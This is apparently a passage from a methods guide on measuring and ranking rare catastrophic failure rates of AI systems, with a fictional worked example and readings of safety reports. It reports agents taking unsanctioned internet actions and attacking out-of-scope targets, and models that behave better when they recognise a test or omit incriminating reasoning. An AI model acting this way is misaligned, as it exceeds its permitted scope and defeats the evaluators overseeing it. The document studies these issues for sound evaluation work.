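For yes-or-no labels, ρ is the variance of the query risks divided by p(1 − p). When failures are rare, even a small ρ can matter. Suppose 1% of prompts have a query risk of 1% and the others have none, so the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Then ρ is about 0.01, and 100 outputs from each prompt are only as informative about the failure rate as about 50 independent outputs. With 10,000 outputs per prompt, each prompt's outputs are only as informative as about 100 independent ones.

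When outputs are clustered by prompt, a chance difference between systems can look real. With independent trials, about 8,100 outputs per system gave a 95% chance of picking the worse of two systems with failure rates of 0.002 and 0.001. If each system's outputs came from its own set of 81 prompts, with a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between outputs from the same prompt, the chance would be only about 70%.

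The warning sign is many failures concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose D has ten failures and A has three, a significant difference under the coin-toss test. If eight of D's failures came from one prompt and the other failures each came from a different prompt, then each system failed on three prompts, and there is little evidence of a difference.

The tester can get a valid interval by resampling whole prompts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with the 82 scientific papers in its data. The researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, included all the comment pairs from each paper drawn, and recalculated the result. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each round also redrew the judge's error rates, so the interval included the uncertainty in those rates. If all of a system's failures come from one of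 100 prompts, about 37% of the redraws leave that prompt out, and the interval correctly extends to zero.

### Counting runs instead of actions

The same problem arises when an agent does several harmful things in one session. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models attempted a cyber security challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

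| | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with at least one | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The institute says that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

If the actions were independent and the first two models were equally prone to them, Mythos 5 would account for at least 17 of the 19 only about 0.16% of the time. But the actions within a run are not independent. Once an agent has started on such a course, its later actions are weak evidence of how often agents start on one. The tester repeats whole runs, so the comparison is 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 against 1 of 35 for the other model. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 1.7%, about eleven times as high. Mythos 5 still looks worse, but the evidence is much weaker.

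Even the runs were not fully independent. AISI reports that the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, and that some agents found and reused accounts and other material left by an earlier agent. If two of the nine Mythos 5 runs had only continued what earlier runs began, the p-value would rise to about 5%. Testers should prevent this by resetting everything an agent can reach before each run.

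The clean runs of the other five models are only weak evidence that those models are less prone to these actions than Mythos 5. They had about nine runs each on average, and a model as prone as Mythos 5 would take no such action in nine runs about 12% of the time.

### A prompt set that favours one system

A prompt set can be unrepresentative as well as small. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, changing a request's wording often changed its query risk by several orders of magnitude, even though none of the 25 rewordings was meant to get around the safeguards.

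One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. These are the estimates for the original wording and for the most harmful rewording that they found for each model:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1 in 670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 710 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 in 7 |

Qwen looks like the safest of the three on the original wording, but it is about a hundred times as risky as the other two on the worst rewording. The tiny figures in the first column are unreliable, and an estimate of zero means only that the method found no harmful answer. The figures in the second column are easier to check. For the most harmful rewordings, Angell and colleagues found that the estimates agreed with the results of 200 plain samples per request.

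Some of the shift may come from rewordings that changed a request's meaning. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent, but one of their printed examples turns a request about beating up a neighbour into one about "physically" confronting him. Even so, a test with one wording per request measures each system's response to that wording, and another wording could produce a different ranking.

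A fixed set of prompts can favour one system by chance, however many outputs the tester draws for each prompt. Suppose 2% of all prompts are dangerous for the first system and 1% for the second, and each system fails on a tenth of its answers to those prompts, so the first is twice as risky. A test of 100 random prompts contains on average two that are dangerous for the first system and one that is dangerous for the second. If the two systems' dangerous prompts are unrelated, there is about an 18% chance that the test contains more dangerous prompts for the second system than for the first, and a 21% chance of a tie.

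With 1,000 outputs per prompt, each dangerous prompt adds about 100 failures. The safer system could then show 100 failures while the riskier one shows none. Anyone who treated the outputs as independent would see this as overwhelming evidence for the wrong ranking. Giving both systems the same prompts removes differences in the prompts' overall difficulty, but not this error, because some prompts are dangerous for only one of the systems.

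If a prompt set is public, a developer may have trained one system to refuse those prompts or similar ones, which lowers its failure rate more on the test than in use.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that they used small existing sets of prompts because ordinary prompts would have produced too few failures to check their method. They suggest building a model of how users write and estimating failure rates on the prompts it generates. A company with logs can draw prompts from them instead.

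The tester can check for this error by randomly dividing the prompts into two halves and ranking the systems on each. Rewordings of the same request must stay in the same half, because they also form a cluster. If a different system ranks worst in each half, the ranking depends on the choice of prompts. The check doesn't show how the systems behave on kinds of prompt that are missing from both halves.

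### Systems that recognise a test

All the estimates so far assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model may fail less often when it recognises that it is being tested, and models differ in how well they recognise tests and how they respond.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize evaluations. Each model read 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and others from real use, and answered questions about where each transcript came from. The score was the AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model tested scored highest.

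A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activations. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested therefore gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link awareness of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined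 to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that tested 25 models for a compliance gap, a difference in how often a model goes along with requests depending on whether it thinks its answers are observed. Only five models had a gap of more than 1%. A gap of 1% is a thousand times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, so a model could hide nearly all its catastrophic outputs during a test and still have a gap far too small to detect in such a study.

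Suppose one system fails in 100 of every million outputs in normal use. During testing, it recognises 90% of the trials as tests and never fails in those, so its measured failure rate is 10 per million. A second system fails in 50 of every million outputs, whether or not it is being tested. The first system is twice as risky in use but looks five times safer in testing.

In a test of 10 million outputs per system, the expected counts are 100 failures for the first system and 500 for the second. A larger test would only measure the wrong rates more precisely, because all the trials share the same bias. Importance sampling and extrapolation don't help, since both rely on how the system behaves under test. The test would rank the systems correctly if the first system recognised fewer than half of the trials as tests, but the tester usually doesn't know what share it recognised.

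Tests can also overstate the failure rate. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A tester therefore can't treat the measured failure rate as a lower limit on the real one.

The best defence is to make the test hard to recognise, for example by replaying logged requests with the same system prompt, tools and formatting as in real use. The tester can then measure how recognisable the test is to each system, using transcripts of that system's own behaviour. Li and colleagues found that which model produced the real-use transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in their scores and could change which model appeared most aware of being tested. They recommend using transcripts from the same model family as the model under test.

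If one system recognises the test much more often than another, its low failure count is weak evidence of safety. The tester can compare its failure rates on the most and the least recognisable trials, provided that the two groups are similar in other ways. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also adjust its activations. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they knew how the model behaved with real users. A tester cannot make that check for a catastrophe that has never occurred in use.

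## A worked selection among four configurations

The company now has a larger budget, 200,000 outputs, and four new configurations called W, X, Y and Z. It wants to know which one produces catastrophic outputs most often. The data in this example are fictional. The company doesn't know the true values, which are:

| Configuration | Failure rate | Average severity (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.0003 | 14 |
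| X | 0.0001 | 18 |
| Y | 0.00002 | 31 |
| Z | 0.00001 | 22 |

A ranking by average severity would place Y as the worst and W as the safest, although W fails fifteen times as often as Y.

An earlier version of the system failed about once in 3,000 outputs. If the worst of the new configurations fails at a similar rate, 50,000 of its outputs would include about 17 failures, which is just enough to make counting them worthwhile.

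### The plan

The company writes down its plan before the first trial:

1. Draw a new query from the logs for every output. An automatic judge screens the outputs, and people review everything it flags.
2. Test 30,000 outputs of each configuration. Compare the leader with each rival by the coin-toss test. Multiply each one-sided p-value by six and drop the rival if the result is below 5%.
3. If more than one configuration remains, test 40,000 more outputs from each of the two with the most failures. Compare those two again on their total counts, with the same multiplier.
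4. Report every configuration that the test hasn't dropped. Name one as the worst only if it is the only one left.

The multiplier comes from counting the ways to make a mistake. The company can name the wrong configuration only if it judges a safer one to be worse than the actual worst one. This could happen with any of the three safer configurations at either of two looks, so there are six possible errors. If each has a probability of at most 5%/6, the probability of naming the wrong configuration is at most 5%. This limit holds even though the company picks the leader after seeing the counts, because the calculation covers every possible leader.

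With only two configurations and one look, only one error would be possible. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that, for normal scores, a one-sided test of the winner against the runner-up then needs no correction.

Correcting for the number of looks matters because each look is another chance for a false result. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) reports a simulation in which common tests meant to have a 5% error rate gave false results up to 15% of the time when the tester could stop at will. The company also fixes the batch sizes in advance, because choosing the size of the second batch based on the first results could push the error probability above 5%.

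### Two looks at the data

At the first look, W has nine failures, X has three, and Y and Z have none.

| Rival | Failures, W to rival | One-sided p-value | Multiplied by six | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 to 3 | 0.073 | 0.44 | Keep |
| Y | 9 to 0 | 0.002 | 0.012 | Drop |
| Z | 9 to 0 | 0.002 | 0.012 | Drop |

The company uses its last 80,000 outputs to test W and X. W fails another 12 times and X another four, bringing their totals to 21 and 7 failures in 70,000 outputs each. If the two were equally risky, W would have at least 21 of the 28 failures about 0.63% of the time. Multiplying by six gives 3.8%, so the company drops X and names W as the configuration with the worst tail risk.

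### Comparison with an equal split

If the company had instead tested 50,000 outputs of each configuration and looked once, the expected counts for W and X would be 15 and 5. Those counts give a one-sided p-value of 0.021. Corrected for three comparisons and one look, it is 0.062, just above the 5% limit.

A sharper test would change that result. In *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, Hung and Fithian (2016) prove that, under mild conditions, a two-tailed test of the winner against the runner-up is enough to show the winner is the best, without further correction. Here the "best" is the configuration with the highest failure rate. The two-tailed test doubles the p-value instead of tripling it, which gives 0.041.

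This shortcut works for the equal split but not at the end of the two-look plan, when Y and Z have fewer outputs than W and X. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) shows that when some estimates are noisier than others, the runner-up may not be the hardest candidate to rule out.

All these p-values come from counts close to their expected values, and a real test would often produce less favorable counts. The last column below gives each plan's chance of ending with W as the only configuration left, calculated from the true failure rates.

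| Plan | Corrected p-value with the counts above | Chance of naming W alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two looks, p-value multiplied by six | 0.038 | 37% |
| Equal split, p-value multiplied by three | 0.062 | 46% |
| Equal split, Hung and Fithian's test | 0.041 | 54% |

The two-look plan gives the lowest p-value in the example but succeeds least often. Its weak point is the first look, where Y or Z survives in nearly half of all runs. In this example, a single failure by Y would be enough for it to survive, because a lead of 9 to 1 has a corrected p-value of 0.064. The plan's one advantage is that about 15% of runs finish after the first look and save 80,000 outputs.

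The company should therefore simulate its plan many times with plausible failure rates before choosing it, instead of checking only the expected counts. If it needs only a best guess, the choice of plan hardly matters, because W ends up with more failures than X about 99% of the time under either one.

### Stopping at any time

A company that wants to check the results after every output needs a stronger guarantee. The stopping threshold that Bhattacharjee and Juneja use for their elimination algorithm provides one. For four configurations and 200,000 outputs, the threshold is about 17, and the lead of 21 to 7 gives an index of only 3.7. At the true failure rates, the index would reach the threshold after about 350,000 outputs from each of W and X, five times as many as the company tested.

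Newer methods based on e-values need much less. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as a gambler's winnings from betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner, 2022) applies the idea to two groups with yes-or-no outcomes. The test multiplies the e-values from successive blocks of data and rejects the hypothesis once the product exceeds 1/α. The chance of a false rejection is at most α, however the tester decides when to stop.

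For W and X, the hypothesis is that W fails no more often than X. Suppose the company bets in advance that W fails three times as often, so that three-quarters of their failures should be W's. Each failure by W then multiplies the winnings by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure by X multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. After 21 failures by W and 7 by X, the winnings are

1.5²¹ × 0.5⁷ ≈ 39

This exceeds 20, the limit for one comparison at the 5% level, but not 60, the limit for three. The company would need about 78,000 outputs from each configuration instead of 70,000, but it could check the results as often as it liked.

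The company must place its bet before seeing the data, and a poor guess greatly reduces the winnings. If it had bet that W fails nine times as often as X, the same failures would give winnings of only about 3. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that tests of this kind are formally equivalent to the combination tests used in adaptive designs, in which experimenters can change a study partway through.

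### An unlucky run

Suppose the first look gives 8, 4, 0 and 0 failures instead. A lead of 8 to 0 has a corrected p-value of 0.023, so the company again drops Y and Z. After the second batch, W has 17 failures and X has 10. The one-sided p-value is 0.12, or 0.74 after multiplying by six, and the company has no budget left.

The company should then report that the worst configuration is W or X and that the test didn't determine which. The calculation behind the multiplier supports this statement too, because it shows that the plan drops the truly worst configuration at most 5% of the time. The reported set therefore contains it at least 95% of the time.

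An exact 95% interval for the ratio of W's failure rate to X's runs from about 0.7 to 4.2, so W could be four times as risky as X, or X could be somewhat riskier than W. It would therefore be wrong to report that they are equally risky. If the company has to act now, it should treat both as candidates for the worst.

Testing a few thousand more outputs and recalculating the p-value would be a third look, which the plan doesn't allow. With e-values, the company could keep testing. Its e-value so far would be 1.5¹⁷ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 1, so the failures so far are no evidence for a threefold difference.

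### The claim that the data support

In the first run, the company could publish this statement:

Of the four configurations, W produces catastrophic outputs most often. A catastrophic output gives working instructions for a weapon or issues an unrequested command that destroys data. We generated each output from a new query drawn from our July to September logs. An automatic judge screened all outputs, and two people reviewed each one that it flagged. The procedure, which we fixed in advance, selects a wrong configuration at most 5% of the time. This bound assumes that outputs fail independently, that the judge misses a similar share of failures in every configuration, and that the configurations behave in the test as they do in use.

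The counts should accompany the statement:

| Configuration | Outputs | Failures | Exact 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 70,000 | 21 | 0.00019 to 0.00046 |
| X | 70,000 | 7 | 0.00004 to 0.00021 |
| Y | 30,000 | 0 | 0 to 0.00012 |
| Z | 30,000 | 0 | 0 to 0.00012 |

The intervals for W and X overlap slightly, but this doesn't contradict the ranking, because comparing two separate intervals is less sensitive than testing the difference. The intervals are also slightly approximate, since they were calculated as if the number of outputs were fixed, when it depended on the first look.

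The assumptions belong in the statement because the 5% covers only chance, not errors by the judge or a configuration that recognises the test.

### How OpenAI reported a similar comparison

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the new model, compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Each model wrote a new final turn for every task, while another model simulated its tools' responses. An automatic monitor graded the misbehaviour in each turn from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

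Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above and Sol received 73, which the card's overview summarizes as "roughly half as many flags". The full section defines the event and reports the inputs, the judge, the number of trials and the counts, but gives no interval or error probability for the counts.

The exact 95% intervals, which a reader can calculate, are about 0.04% to 0.09% of tasks for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol. If the models were equally prone to such actions, Sol would get at least 73 of the 107 flags about once in 10,000 times. This assumes that the tasks are independent, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

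The judge is a bigger concern. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If the judge caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but less than about 42% of Astra's, the true order of the two models would be the reverse of the measured one. Reporting the judge's sensitivity for each model beside these counts would therefore be more useful than reporting an interval.

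In 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags. This check can't account for awareness that a model doesn't express.

Neither model received a grade 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, so the comparison can't rank the models on the most severe category. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on how often the monitor would flag such actions is about 1 in 18,000 of these tasks for each model.

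Another result in the card shows why a claim has to describe its inputs. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cyber security challenges and watched for attacks on targets outside the permitted scope. Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The change in instructions reduced the failure rate thirtyfold, which is more than the difference between W and any other configuration except Z.

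### The configurations that the company dropped

The company dropped Y because it is very unlikely to be the worst, but that doesn't make Y acceptable. With no failures in 30,000 outputs, the 95% upper bound on Y's failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. A million outputs would include about 100 catastrophes at that rate and about 20 at Y's true rate.

Suppose the company can accept at most one failure in 100,000 outputs. Showing that Y meets this limit would take about 300,000 outputs without a failure, which is more than the budget allows. Y would almost certainly not pass, since it would average about six failures in a test of that size.

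The data also don't establish which configuration is the second worst. X failed seven times in 70,000 outputs and Y not at all in 30,000. If they were equally risky, all seven failures would come from X about 8% of the time, because X produced 70% of their combined outputs. If the company withdraws W, it still has to test whether the configuration it wants to use has an acceptable failure rate.
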